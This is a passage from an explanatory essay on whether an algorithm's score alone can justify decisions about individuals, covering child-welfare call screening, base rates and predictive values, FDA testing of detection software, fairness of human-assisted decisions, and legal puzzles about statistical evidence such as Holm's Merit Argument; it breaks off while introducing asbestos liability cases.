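# Algorithmic Output as the Sole Evidence for Automated Decisions

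## What it means to decide on an algorithm's output alone

Banks, clinics, welfare offices and immigration authorities often have to act on a fact about a person that they cannot observe at the time, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has an eye disease, or whether a child is safe at home. Many of them use an algorithm to estimate that fact. Often the estimate is kept in a file with other evidence, such as letters, interview notes or an examination report. But in a fully automated decision, which takes effect without a person weighing the case, the estimate may be the only evidence. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists disagree about whether the estimate alone can be enough.

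*Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) gives the example of a county whose child-protection service receives a growing number of calls and wants its case workers to spend their time on the genuine ones. The county installs an algorithm to sort the calls. When a call comes in about a child named Hannah, the algorithm retrieves public records about her and returns a risk score of 3 out of 10, which means that three of every ten children with similar records suffer mistreatment. Because the score is too low, the county screens the call out and nobody visits Hannah.

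The caller presumably had something to report, but in Holm's example the algorithm works from the records and the caller's words don't affect the outcome. Holm invented the county, basing it partly on a real hotline that Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018) studied in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. At the real hotline, the software only supports the staff. Holm made his system automatic to keep attention on the value of the evidence.

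### From records to a decision

A score and a threshold connect Hannah's records to the county's inaction. A real screening tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016, shows what goes into each. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that the developers searched nearly 77,000 past referrals, with some 800 kinds of administrative data, for the features that best predicted what later happened to the child. The resulting model takes a new family's data and returns a score from 1 to 20.

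The current model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Holm uses the term merit property for the feature that makes a given treatment right for a person who has it. For a case worker's visit, the merit property is mistreatment, and this is what a call screener wants to know about. Removal is a proxy for mistreatment that also depends on the judgement of agencies and courts. Holm's imaginary algorithm predicts mistreatment itself, which makes his example simpler than practice and somewhat more favourable to the algorithm.

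A score need not be a probability, either. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. A score of 1 meant a predicted chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20, the highest, meant 48%. Someone who reads 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance overestimates the predicted risk more than fivefold. The tool displayed the percentages in a corner of the screen, but staff appear to have discussed only the scores.

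Removal is rare, so even high scores go with modest probabilities. The share of a population that has a feature is called the feature's base rate. In the Colorado trial, about 2% of the children went into foster care over 17 months, a little less than the two years that the tool's predictions cover. A probability of 14% is high by comparison. Holm gives no base rate for his county. If one call in ten there concerned a mistreated child, Hannah's 3 out of 10 would be three times the average, and the county would still not send anyone.

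Holm also assumes that the score is calibrated, which means that scores match frequencies. For example, about three in ten of the children scored at 3 out of 10 do suffer mistreatment. Calibration is a property of groups, so about thirty of a hundred children with Hannah's score need a visit, but the score can't be used to identify which thirty. A calibrated algorithm can also be uninformative. An algorithm that assigned every child the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between children.

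The threshold is the score above which the county acts. Holm assumes that the county sets it to get as many decisions right as possible, which puts it at one half if the scores are calibrated. Let *p* be the probability of mistreatment. Screening the call out is a mistake with probability *p*, and sending a case worker is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so a visit is less likely to be a mistake only if *p* is above 0.5. This counts both mistakes as equally bad. If missing a mistreated child is instead *k* times as bad as a needless visit, a visit is worth making when *kp* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 4 the threshold drops to 0.2, and Hannah's unchanged score now leads to a visit. The data don't determine *k*, so someone at the county has to choose it.

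In the Colorado figures, for example, no score corresponds to a removal probability above one half, so a rule that used the displayed percentages to predict removal as accurately as possible would investigate no one. The teams in the trial sent an investigator in about 30% of referrals. In Allegheny County, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven. Other calls have no default, and supervisors regularly override the defaults.

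### Who decides, and on what evidence

A machine decided Hannah's case, and it used only its own score. Either of these facts could be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse in this example. Holm starts from a definition about the decider, who defers to an automated system "with little or no human input", and then adds an assumption about the evidence.

Algorithmic evidence is an algorithm's output (a score, a class, a match or a flag) used as a reason to believe something about a case. Other evidence is anything else that bears on the case, such as documents, testimony, an examination or the person's own account. A decision rests on exclusively algorithmic evidence when the output is the only evidence for it, whether a person or a system makes the decision. Either may decide with or without other evidence, and all four combinations occur. Several examples in the table come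 from *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a study of European law and of the systems that migration authorities use.

| | The output is the only evidence | There is other evidence too |
|---|---|---|
| A machine decides | Holm's county screens out the call about Hannah; a lender's website refuses a credit application automatically | Norway's immigration directorate lets software grant residence permits to family members on their applications |
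| A person decides | A bank employee refuses a loan because of a credit agency's score, with no discretion to do otherwise | A team in Colorado weighs the score with the caller's account and the family's history |

Machines that take in testimony or documents are the least clear case. The Norwegian software can only grant applications, and a caseworker handles the rest. Elsewhere, the evidence is poor by the time it reaches the machine. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated system that determined whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor who visited one of them recorded no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. The assessor had seen the person's condition, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

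Whether a caller's account or an assessor's report counts as other evidence is partly a matter of classification. If software uses an assessor's report to compute a score and acts on the score, the decision rests on the output alone, although the output depends on somebody's visit. Hannah's public records are also about her, but they serve only to place her among similar children, whereas a caller's account or an assessor's report describes her own situation. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether that difference matters.

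The bank employee in the table deserves closer attention because people often treat a human's presence as the remedy. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a broad consensus that using a statistical algorithm's outputs is unobjectionable as long as a human makes the final decision. The UK Home Office made this argument about a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. According to Palmiotto, it maintained that the tool allocated applications but did not decide them.

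An employee who has only the score has the same evidence as the software. Accepting the score adds a person to the process but no new evidence, and the employee could reject it only on a hunch or a general distrust of scores. Palmiotto calls this kind of involvement a "token gesture", in which the human accepts the output and considers no other relevant factor. Palmiotto's example is a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the facts showed that the bank had no discretion.

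A person can bring other evidence into a decision only if they have some and are free to act on it. The Colorado procedure met both conditions. A team of about five social workers first heard the full record of the call. Then one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the score, and the team talked until it agreed. The text of incoming referrals never reached the servers that ran the algorithm, so the caller's account of the current allegation gave the team evidence that the score could not reflect. Training for the trial included examples of how this evidence could outweigh the score. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history in the system and a low score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but there should be no investigation if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

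Workers could look up nearly all the information that went into a family's score, so a worker who is alarmed by a string of old referrals and then treats a score of 19 as confirmation has counted the same records twice.

Hotline workers in Allegheny County are in a similar position. They have what the caller told them and hundreds of items of administrative data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) explains that the county meant the score to help where the call is insufficient or inconclusive. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting, not replacing, professional judgement. The county also keeps the score from the investigators so that their findings are independent of it. A high score that prevails therefore leads to new evidence that the county can use to check the suspicion, while a low score that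 prevails leads to none. In Colorado, families whose referral a team screens out often never learn that anyone reported them. If Hannah is one of the three in ten, her county's procedure will not reveal it unless somebody calls again.

### A stipulation and two opposed views

Holm writes that in the cases he discusses "the decision must be based exclusively on the evidence afforded by the algorithm". The "must" is a working assumption that defines this class of cases, so that he can assess what the output is worth by itself. He is not recommending that anyone decide this way. The assumption does not hold for every fully automated system, as the Norwegian permits show.

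The view that decisions should rest on the output alone is a separate one. The main reason for it, which Holm reports without endorsing the conclusion, is that algorithms can be at least as accurate as procedures involving people and can handle more cases faster. A second is consistency, since software applies a fixed rule the same way every time, as Barocas and his co-authors acknowledge before they turn to the drawbacks. Allegheny County's experience gives this some support. Before the county had the tool, its staff could consult the records themselves, and they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. However, the county seems to have sorted those cases by the score the tool would have given, so the comparison assumes that the tool's scores are accurate.

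These reasons support using the output, but they support using it alone only if adding other evidence, or the people who would weigh it, would not improve the decisions. Neither county has acted on that assumption. Both introduced their tools as aids, and Grimon and Mills did not include an algorithm-only group in their trial because it was not legally or practically feasible.

The opposite view is that a decision about a person must not rest on the output alone. Holm argues that deciding what someone merits requires a justified belief about that person, and that statistics about similar people cannot justify that belief. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, holds that only human judgement can assess a case on its own merits. Barocas and his co-authors object that people facing an automated system may be unable to correct an error or raise a fact that the designers provided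 no field for.

Answering Binns's objection requires a person, while answering Holm's requires another kind of evidence. The bank employee with nothing but a credit score satisfies at most Binns's requirement. Holm's conclusion is also weaker than "must not" suggests, because he regards the lack of proper evidence as a reason against such decisions that gains in accuracy or other values may outweigh.

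Testing the two opposed views requires asking what an output is worth by itself, whether a high enough probability can ever justify a decision about a particular person, and whether an output is always just a fact about a group. On the last question, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, argue that some probabilities computed by software are not just facts about a group. The test also requires examining the record of what people do with further evidence once they have it, what courts and legislatures demand, and what happened when an agency acted on a score or a match alone.

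## Why and how the output is assessed on its own

Holm gives two reasons for assessing a score on its own, even though many agencies that use one also have other evidence. First, algorithms are likely to automate more and more decisions, and in some of them nobody will add anything to the output. Second, if the output proves insufficient, that finding shows where a decision-maker needs another kind of evidence. Holm words the second reason as though the insufficiency were already settled. The assessment is just as useful if an output turns out to be good enough for some decisions, since an agency could then reserve its interviews and home visits for the others.

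Another, practical reason to assess the output on its own is to find out what the other evidence and the team's judgement contribute. Suppose a team with a score and a caller's account gets 85 decisions out of 100 right. If the score alone would have produced 70 right decisions, the account and the team's judgement helped a good deal. If it would have produced 90, the team made the results worse. The Colorado trial measured how much the score helped the team, but it had no algorithm-only group, so it couldn't directly measure what the team contributed.

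### Counting right and wrong flags

An evaluator assesses an output on its own by comparing it with the truth in many cases. This is simplest when the output has only two values, such as flag and no flag. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao 2023) uses an abstract test whose numbers could apply to a county like Hannah's. Suppose the county receives 1,000 calls and 100 of them concern a mistreated child, a base rate of 10%. The test flags 90% of the mistreated children (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the other children unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 mistreated children and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900.

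The four possible results make up a confusion matrix. The table gives them for this county and for another with a base rate of 30%.

| Per 1,000 calls | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistreated and flagged (true positives) | 90 | 270 |
| Not mistreated but flagged (false positives) | 180 | 140 |
| Not mistreated and not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 560 |
| Mistreated but not flagged (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
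| Share of flags that are right (positive predictive value) | 90/270 = 33% | 270/410 = 66% |
| Share of unflagged calls rightly left unflagged (negative predictive value) | 720/730 = 99% | 560/590 = 95% |

A worker looking at a flagged call needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged child is in fact mistreated. For the same test, it is one in three in the first county and about two in three in the second. It is lower in the first county because nine children there are not mistreated for every one who is, which leaves more room for false flags. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). For this test it reaches one half at a base rate of about 18%. Someone who hears that the test is "90% sensitive" and concludes that a flag is 90% likely to be right has confused the probability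 of a flag given mistreatment with the probability of mistreatment given a flag.

The test's likelihood ratio is the same in both counties. A flag is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable for a mistreated child as for a child who is not mistreated. It therefore multiplies the odds of mistreatment by 4.5, from 1:9 to 1:2 in the first county and from 3:7 to roughly 2:1 in the second. A second piece of evidence would multiply the odds again.

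Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading. If the first county visits every flagged family and no others, it decides 810 of 1,000 cases correctly. If it visits nobody, it decides 900 correctly. Under Holm's assumption that the county wants as many right decisions as possible, it should therefore not act on the flags, even though they pick out 90 of the 100 children who need help. Visiting the flagged families is better if missing a mistreated child is more than twice as bad as a needless visit. If it is more than 72 times as bad, the county should visit everyone. In the second county, acting on the flags gives 830 right decisions and visiting nobody gives 700, so the test is worth using even if both mistakes count equally.

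If the algorithm produces a score, the county can also move the threshold. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity, here 20%) at every threshold. Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mistreated child scores higher than a randomly chosen child who is not mistreated. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance. The area doesn't depend on the base rate either, so an algorithm with a large area can still be wrong about most of the children it flags.

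Sensitivity as a diagnostic measure is a frequency over many cases, but epistemologists who write about statistical evidence use the word differently. As Chiao explains, they mean whether, in a single case, one would still have believed a claim if it had been false.

All these calculations assume that we know the truth about the unflagged children too. A county that visits only flagged families can work out the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because it never finds the 10 children it missed. One remedy is to act on a random selection of the cases that score below the threshold. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (Parkes and Vohra, 2019) mentions a proposal of this kind for lending, in which a bank approves everyone with a high enough score and a random selection of the rest. The bank would then see how often people it would otherwise have refused repay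 their loans. In child protection, this would mean investigating some families whose scores give no reason to suspect them.

### Testing software with and without its user

Medical regulators distinguish between software's own performance and how clinicians use it. In September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on computer-assisted detection, software that marks places on an X-ray or scan where a clinician should look for an abnormality. The agency recommends that manufacturers do a standalone performance assessment, which measures the device "by itself, in the absence of any interaction with a clinician".

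For this assessment, the manufacturer collects images that its developers have not used and establishes where the abnormalities are, for example with a panel of experts. It fixes the scoring rules before running the software, then reports how many abnormalities the software marked and how many false marks it made. The report includes confidence intervals and separate results for groups such as small and large lesions. The FDA discourages manufacturers from reusing test images, because repeated use can tune the software to them.

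Manufacturers may add diseased cases to a test set, since a representative sample might contain very few. This need not change the sensitivity or specificity, but it does change the predictive values. If half the cases in a test set were positive, Chiao's test would produce 450 true flags and 100 false ones per 1,000 cases, a positive predictive value of 82%, compared with 33% at a base rate of 10%. The FDA cautions that estimates from such an enriched set may not hold for the patients on whom clinicians will use the device.

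The companion guidance, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies of clinicians using the software. Typically, several clinicians read the same images with and without the software's marks. If they do so in separate sessions, the agency recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that they don't remember the images. If the software is meant as a second reader, the clinicians read each image unaided before seeing the marks. The difference between the two readings is an estimate of the software's effect on clinicians' performance. That effect can depend on factors that a standalone test leaves out, such as when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are, and whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the software can detect.

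Two devices with similar sensitivity and false positive rates may mark different structures, and the FDA notes that this could make a real difference in the clinic. For example, a device that finds the tumours radiologists tend to overlook adds much more than one that finds those they usually find anyway, even if the two have identical standalone figures.

For this reason the agency accepts standalone results without a clinician study only in limited circumstances, most likely for a modified version of a device already on the market. The manufacturer must compare the two versions on the same images and show that one kind of error has become rarer without the other becoming more common, and that the marks fall in roughly the same places. Otherwise the manufacturer should usually expect to run a study with clinicians, and it should submit standalone results either way. These are recommendations,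 but for some software, including programs that analyse mammograms for breast cancer, binding rules require the manufacturer to show that the device improves clinicians' performance.

Good standalone results are not enough reason for a clinician to use the output as the only evidence. The agency suggests that the label of a detection device include a warning that the user "should not rely solely on the output" and should review all the patient's images.

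Even if clinicians find more tumours with the software, their patients might not live longer. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study that found manufacturers or researchers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices for patient outcomes.

More recent FDA documents still distinguish testing a device from testing its use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA lists measures a manufacturer might report for an AI device, including sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, and asks for results in important subgroups. For devices built on generative AI, the FDA (2026) outlined a possible approach in August that starts with benchmarking outside the clinic and then moves to "clinical confirmation". According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach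 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper is for discussion only and sets no requirements.

Some scores can reach clinicians without the agency reviewing either kind of test. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* (2026) describes how the agency changed its treatment of decision-support software in January 2026. The agency's examples of programs that manufacturers may sell without prior review now include one that calculates a risk score, provided that the input data have an established relevance to the recommendation.

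### When a person acts on the output

In Hannah's county the software acts on its own classification, so the error rates of the output are also the error rates of the decisions. If a person can overrule the software, the two may differ. Suppose workers in the county with the 10% base rate overrule half of the 270 flags at random. They then visit 45 mistreated children and 90 others. The sensitivity of the whole procedure drops to 45%, its specificity rises to 90%, and one visit in three is still justified. To raise that share, the workers must overrule false flags more often than true ones, which they can do reliably only with information that the score doesn't reflect.

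Parkes and Vohra point out that even if an algorithm's output meets a fairness standard, people's decisions may not meet it unless they strictly follow the algorithm. In one online experiment they cite, participants were more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimate when the defendant was black. Conversely, an output that violates some standard of fairness may still lead to fairer decisions than people made without it.

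Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, prove that removing group membership from a prediction can increase the disparity between groups in the decisions people make with it. In their model, somebody estimates a quantity, such as a test score, for a person from one of two groups. The disparity is the difference between the estimates for two people who differ only in their group.

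One version of the algorithm ignores a person's group and predicts the average result of all similar people in past data. Another predicts the average result of similar people in the same group. If software applies these predictions directly, the group-blind version produces no disparity, and the group-specific version on average reproduces the existing difference between the groups.

Now suppose that a human makes the estimate, knows which group the person belongs to, and overestimates the difference between the groups. A group-blind prediction can correct this human's view of the average level, but it contains no information about the difference, so the exaggerated belief still affects the decision. A group-specific prediction moves that belief towards the truth because it includes this information.

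In the simplest version of the model, let δ be the difference that the human believes in and Δ the true one. There are *n* past cases, half from each group. Individual results vary around their group's average with variance σ², and τ² is the variance of the human's prior belief about each average. With the group-blind prediction, the disparity in the human's decisions remains δ. With the group-specific prediction, its expected value is

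(σ²δ + (*n*/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (*n*/2)τ²).

This is a weighted average of the belief and the truth, and the truth gets more weight as the data grow. Suppose the human believes the difference is 10 points when it is actually 2, with σ = 10, τ = 5 and 24 past cases. The expected disparities are as follows.

| | Software applies the prediction | The human uses the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction ignores the group | 0 | 10 |
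| Prediction is specific to the group | 2 | 4 |

An evaluator who looked only at the output would choose the group-blind version as fairer, but the human's decisions would then show the larger disparity. Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs with high probability in large samples under more general beliefs. They also prove that when there is some true difference, the group-specific version also makes the human's decisions more accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment therefore disappears when a human makes the decision, although it holds in large samples when software acts alone.

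The theorems need several assumptions. The human must want only to be accurate and must update beliefs as probability theory prescribes, so the model leaves out people who follow a machine blindly and people who simply dislike a group. The human must believe the difference between the groups is larger than it is, and the true difference must be zero or run in the direction the human expects. Some data must be able to change that belief. The human sees one prediction at a time, and individual results follow a normal distribution with the same known variance in both groups. Without the exaggerated belief, the group-blind prediction need not produce the larger disparity. Disparity between otherwise similar people is only one of several notions of fairness.

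The researchers tested the idea on 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education. They also saw an average score for other test-takers, calculated either for everyone together or for men and women separately. Women had done better on average, but participants who saw the joint average gave men higher estimates overall. When participants saw separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

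These preliminary results fit the model only in part. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores among men and women, but they don't seem to have thought that women do worse than similar men. When the researchers compared profiles balanced for age and education, participants given the joint average rated men and women about equally, and the separate averages widened the gap in women's favour. The experiment supports the particular mechanism less well than the general claim that decisions can have a disparity which the predictions lack.

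An evaluator therefore has to study the decisions themselves to find out how they turn out. A randomised trial is the natural method, but an agency may be unwilling to randomise. Parkes and Vohra recommend regression discontinuity as a substitute, which compares cases just below a threshold with cases just above it. At Allegheny County's hotline, where a score of 18 can trigger an investigation by default, an evaluator would compare families who narrowly missed that score with families who narrowly reached it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their children's outcomes estimates the effect of crossing the threshold, including the supervisors' overrides. The estimate applies only to families near the threshold, so it gives little information about a child with a score as low as Hannah's.

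## Whether a high probability is enough to decide about a person

Testing an output on its own gives a probability that it is right. In the two counties above, a flag was right one time in three or two times in three, and a better algorithm might be right 99 times in 100. Legal scholars have argued since at least the 1970s about whether even a probability that high is enough to act against one person. They were discussing courts, and Holm applies their puzzle to algorithms.

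### The prison yard and the eyewitness

In one thought experiment, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One prisoner takes no part, but nobody can tell which. The only evidence against Hank, one of the prisoners, is that he was in the yard. The probability that he is guilty is 0.99, yet most scholars think a court should not convict him on this evidence.

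Now suppose the court has a witness instead of the headcount. She testifies that she saw Hank join the attack, and witnesses like her are right 95% of the time. Most people would accept a conviction, although the risk of punishing an innocent man is five times as high. The usual explanation is that the witness reports something about Hank, while the headcount would be almost the same whether or not he took part. The risk is higher only if her testimony replaces the headcount. If the court had both, and the witness was equally reliable about guilty and innocent prisoners, her testimony would raise the odds of guilt from 99:1 to 1,881:1.

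The numbers have changed over the years. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss quotes a 1979 version by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, in which 24 of 25 prisoners killed the guard while the other hid in a shed.

Criminal courts' demand for near certainty doesn't by itself explain why Hank should go free, because the same problem arises in civil cases, where a claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is about 70% reliable recognises the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony but typically not the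 market share, even though the probabilities are equal.

The reluctance to rely on statistical evidence may fade when the probability is very high. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, reports that psychologists have also found this reluctance in experiments, but that a later study found it largely absent when the probability was 99.9%. Ross also imagines a route where one company runs the only regular service and only one passing bus in 10,000 belongs to anyone else. Holding that company liable seems much less objectionable, although the evidence is just as statistical.

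Holm argues that an algorithm's score is the same kind of evidence as the headcount. Hannah's records place her in a group of similar children, just as Hank's presence in the yard places him in a group of prisoners. If a court may not punish Hank, a bank that refuses him a loan because people like him usually default needs to explain why its decision is different.

### Holm's Merit Argument

Holm's decision norm is that a decision-maker should allocate a benefit or burden to someone if and only if the decision-maker is justified in believing that the person has the merit property. His Merit Argument runs as follows.

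1. If a decision-maker should give a person some benefit or burden provided that the person has a certain feature, then that feature is the merit property for the decision.
2. If a feature is the merit property, the decision-maker must be justified in believing that the person has it when making the allocation.
3. Purely statistical evidence does not justify such a belief.
4. An algorithmic decision-maker that has only purely statistical evidence therefore cannot meet the norm.
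5. So it should not make allocative decisions on that evidence.

The opening premise is close to a definition, but Holm uses an example to show what it rules out. A bank lends to people with full-time jobs and has a file that records who they are. It marks the applicants to approve, but its computer breaks down before it can pay anyone. The bank has to assess everybody again with an algorithm that predicts full-time employment accurately. Its evidence is now statistical, but an applicant still merits the loan by having a full-time job, and a high probability of having one is only a sign of that.

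The argument depends mostly on its premise about belief. Someone can be nearly sure of a thing without believing it outright. A person with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery should be extremely confident that it has lost, but many philosophers say she shouldn't believe this outright before she hears the result. To defend the premise, Holm has to show that decisions about loans and inspections require outright belief, and he does so by comparing them with blame.

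He takes his account of blame from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In one of her examples, a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Buchak stipulates that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, so the probability that Jake took it is 10/11, or about 91%. If the owner had to bet, she should bet on Jake. But if she accused him, he could fairly protest that her evidence was only about men in general. If a witness who is right 90% of the time said they saw Jake take the phone, the owner could believe he did it and blame him, even though the probability would be slightly lower.

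Buchak also points out that the amount of blame depends on the seriousness of the act. Someone who is 99% sure that a friend stole a chocolate bar feels mild indignation. Someone who is 20% sure that the friend robbed a hungry orphan should withhold blame, even if 20% of the blame for that crime would be more than the theft of a chocolate bar deserves. Likewise, courts do not impose a two-year sentence when they are 90% sure of guilt and a four-year sentence when they are 95% sure. In Buchak's account, blaming someone takes a yes-or-no judgement about what happened and a separate judgement about how much blame it deserves.

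Holm finds the same two judgements in allocations. A bank decides whether an applicant has the merit property, and separately decides what someone with that property should receive. He bases the premise that statistics cannot support the first, yes-or-no judgement on several competing accounts of what such evidence lacks, without choosing between them.

### Whether an allocation is like blame

Buchak's own examples suggest that many decisions about people are unlike blame. A doctor has to choose between two drugs, one of which works better for patients with a certain harmless condition. The test for the condition is expensive and painful, but the condition is much more common in the group the patient was born into. Buchak thinks the doctor should use that statistic. A policeman deciding which drivers to stop should not use a similar one, even if members of some group are more often impaired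 on that stretch of road. Stopping a driver, unlike prescribing a drug, implies a judgement of the person's character.

Holm extends her account to cases on both sides of this distinction. One is a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, in which software uses images of the retina to decide who sees a specialist. A patient called Harry scores 2 out of 10 and is told to come back in a year. Nobody has judged Harry's character, so on Buchak's reasoning the programme may rely on the probabilities. A case worker's visit, however, implies something about a child's parents, and a refused loan may suggest that the applicant is unreliable. Holm's comparison is most convincing for decisions like these, which come close to an accusation. It is weaker for the decision actually made about Hannah, since leaving a family alone involves no accusation.

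Visits and examinations are also ways of finding things out. Holm says that the children who merit a visit are those who suffer mistreatment, but a county doesn't need to believe that a child is mistreated before it sends someone to check. If it already had a justified belief that the child was mistreated, it would have less reason to check.

The norm allows a visit only when the county is justified in believing that the child is mistreated. If statistics never justify that belief, applying the norm strictly also has the odd consequence that a county with only statistics should visit nobody, however high the score. Holm objects to screening Hannah out because the county isn't justified in believing that she is safe either, but his norm doesn't require that belief for withholding a visit. A criminal court that cannot settle whether a defendant is guilty acquits, but the county has no such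 default, because doing nothing can also be a serious mistake.

Philosophers still disagree about Buchak's view that belief governs blame while probability governs bets. Schulz criticises it in *Decisions about Blame and Punishment*, while Quanbeck argues in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* that belief has a special relationship to blame that degrees of confidence lack. Even if Quanbeck is right, Holm's argument also requires that allocating a loan or a medical examination be sufficiently similar to blaming someone.

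### Acting on probability and costs

The rival view needs no beliefs about the person, only a probability and the costs of the two possible mistakes. It is the rule that lowered the threshold for visiting Hannah to 0.2, here with a separate cost for each mistake. If *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false positive, such as punishing an innocent person, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative, such as letting a guilty one go, acting is better when

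*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

With a conviction threshold of 0.9, a court should convict Hank in both versions of the case. If punishing an innocent man is more than 99 times as bad as freeing a guilty one, it should acquit him in both. If it is between 19 and 99 times as bad, the court should convict on the headcount and acquit on the witness's word. Most people think the reverse, but no ratio supports their verdict as long as the same mistake is equally bad in both versions. Either their verdict is wrong, or the decision should depend on something besides the probability of guilt and how bad each mistake is.

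Enoch and colleagues argue for accuracy by asking which of two criminal justice systems one would want one's children to live under. System A is better by philosophers' standards of evidence, perhaps because it convicts only when the court knows that the accused is guilty. System B falls short of those standards but is more accurate, so it is less likely to convict an innocent person. They would choose B, and they call a preference for A "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism". In the prison yard example, a hundred convictions on testimony alone would include about five innocent people, while convicting everyone in the yard would include one. A parent who knew only these figures would have good reason to prefer a system that convicts everyone in the yard.

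They are still cautious about letting courts convict on statistics, for a practical reason. People would have less incentive to obey the law if a court would hold them liable on the same statistics whatever they did. This concern is relevant to theft or unpaid debts, but nobody chooses to have an eye disease, so it gives no reason to keep statistics out of Harry's screening.

Enoch and colleagues also say their opponents could still argue that blame might require knowledge, and that certain legal findings might be legitimate only if blame would be appropriate. They doubt that anyone can work out the details plausibly. Enoch and Spectre later returned to whether people can properly resent someone on statistical grounds, and described their progress as limited.

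Holm argues that an allocation must be legitimate as well as accurate, meaning that the people affected should accept it and conform to it. He says that maximising accuracy amounts to betting on what the world is like, whereas a decision about what someone merits should settle that question. He thinks this difference helps explain the common complaint that automated systems fail to treat people as individuals.

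The reply shows how someone could consistently care about more than accuracy, but not that the parents in the thought experiment are mistaken or that a patient would object to a bet that gets more diagnoses right. It works only if allocations express judgements of merit, and it gives no new reason to accept that premise to someone who doubts it for medical referrals. Chiao takes a middle position on accuracy. He thinks there is always a reason to want more accurate verdicts, but that other values can outweigh it.

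### Decisions about risk

Some decisions seem to be about probability. A judge deciding on bail has to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit an offence before trial. Chiao compares two judges. One defers to a risk tool based on age, sex and the alleged offence, and the other personally considers factors such as demeanour, criminal record and lack of steady work. Both judges rely on generalisations about what people like the defendant tend to do, but only the tool's have been checked against data. Krauss notes that statistical evidence is already decisive in some bail and sentencing decisions, which do not have to meet the standard of proof for guilt.

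If the merit property for detention is posing a high enough risk, a well-calibrated score could satisfy Holm's norm. Buchak accepts that statistics can justify a belief about a chance, and in this case the judge needs to know the chance.

Holm's example of the broken computer suggests that having to guess whether a person has a feature doesn't make the probability of that feature the thing that matters. Otherwise, a court could say that it was punishing Hank for being 99% likely to be guilty. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the decision would still have been right if the person turned out to lack the feature. Convicting an innocent man is wrong even if he was very likely to be guilty. But visiting a family whose child turns out to be safe, or examining an eye that turns out to be healthy, may have been entirely reasonable. By this test, Holm's inspections and referrals are largely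 decisions about risk.

Bail is harder to classify. Society detains people to prevent harm, which makes the risk relevant, but detention also takes away their freedom. If a judge detains everyone with a 30% risk of missing court, seven in ten would have turned up. The argument from risk is therefore strongest when the burden on the person is light. It also doesn't excuse an inaccurate tool, and Krauss mentions the concern that some of these tools are racially biased.

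### People who can have no better evidence

The discussion so far has mostly concerned fairness to people burdened by a decision, but Ross argues that refusing statistical evidence can be unjust to people whom someone has already harmed. In the leading real examples, labourers who had worked for several employers developed mesothelioma, a fatal disease caused by asbestos. All the employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. Doctors then thought that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could show scientifically whose fibre had caused it, so every claim would have failed under the ordinary rules.

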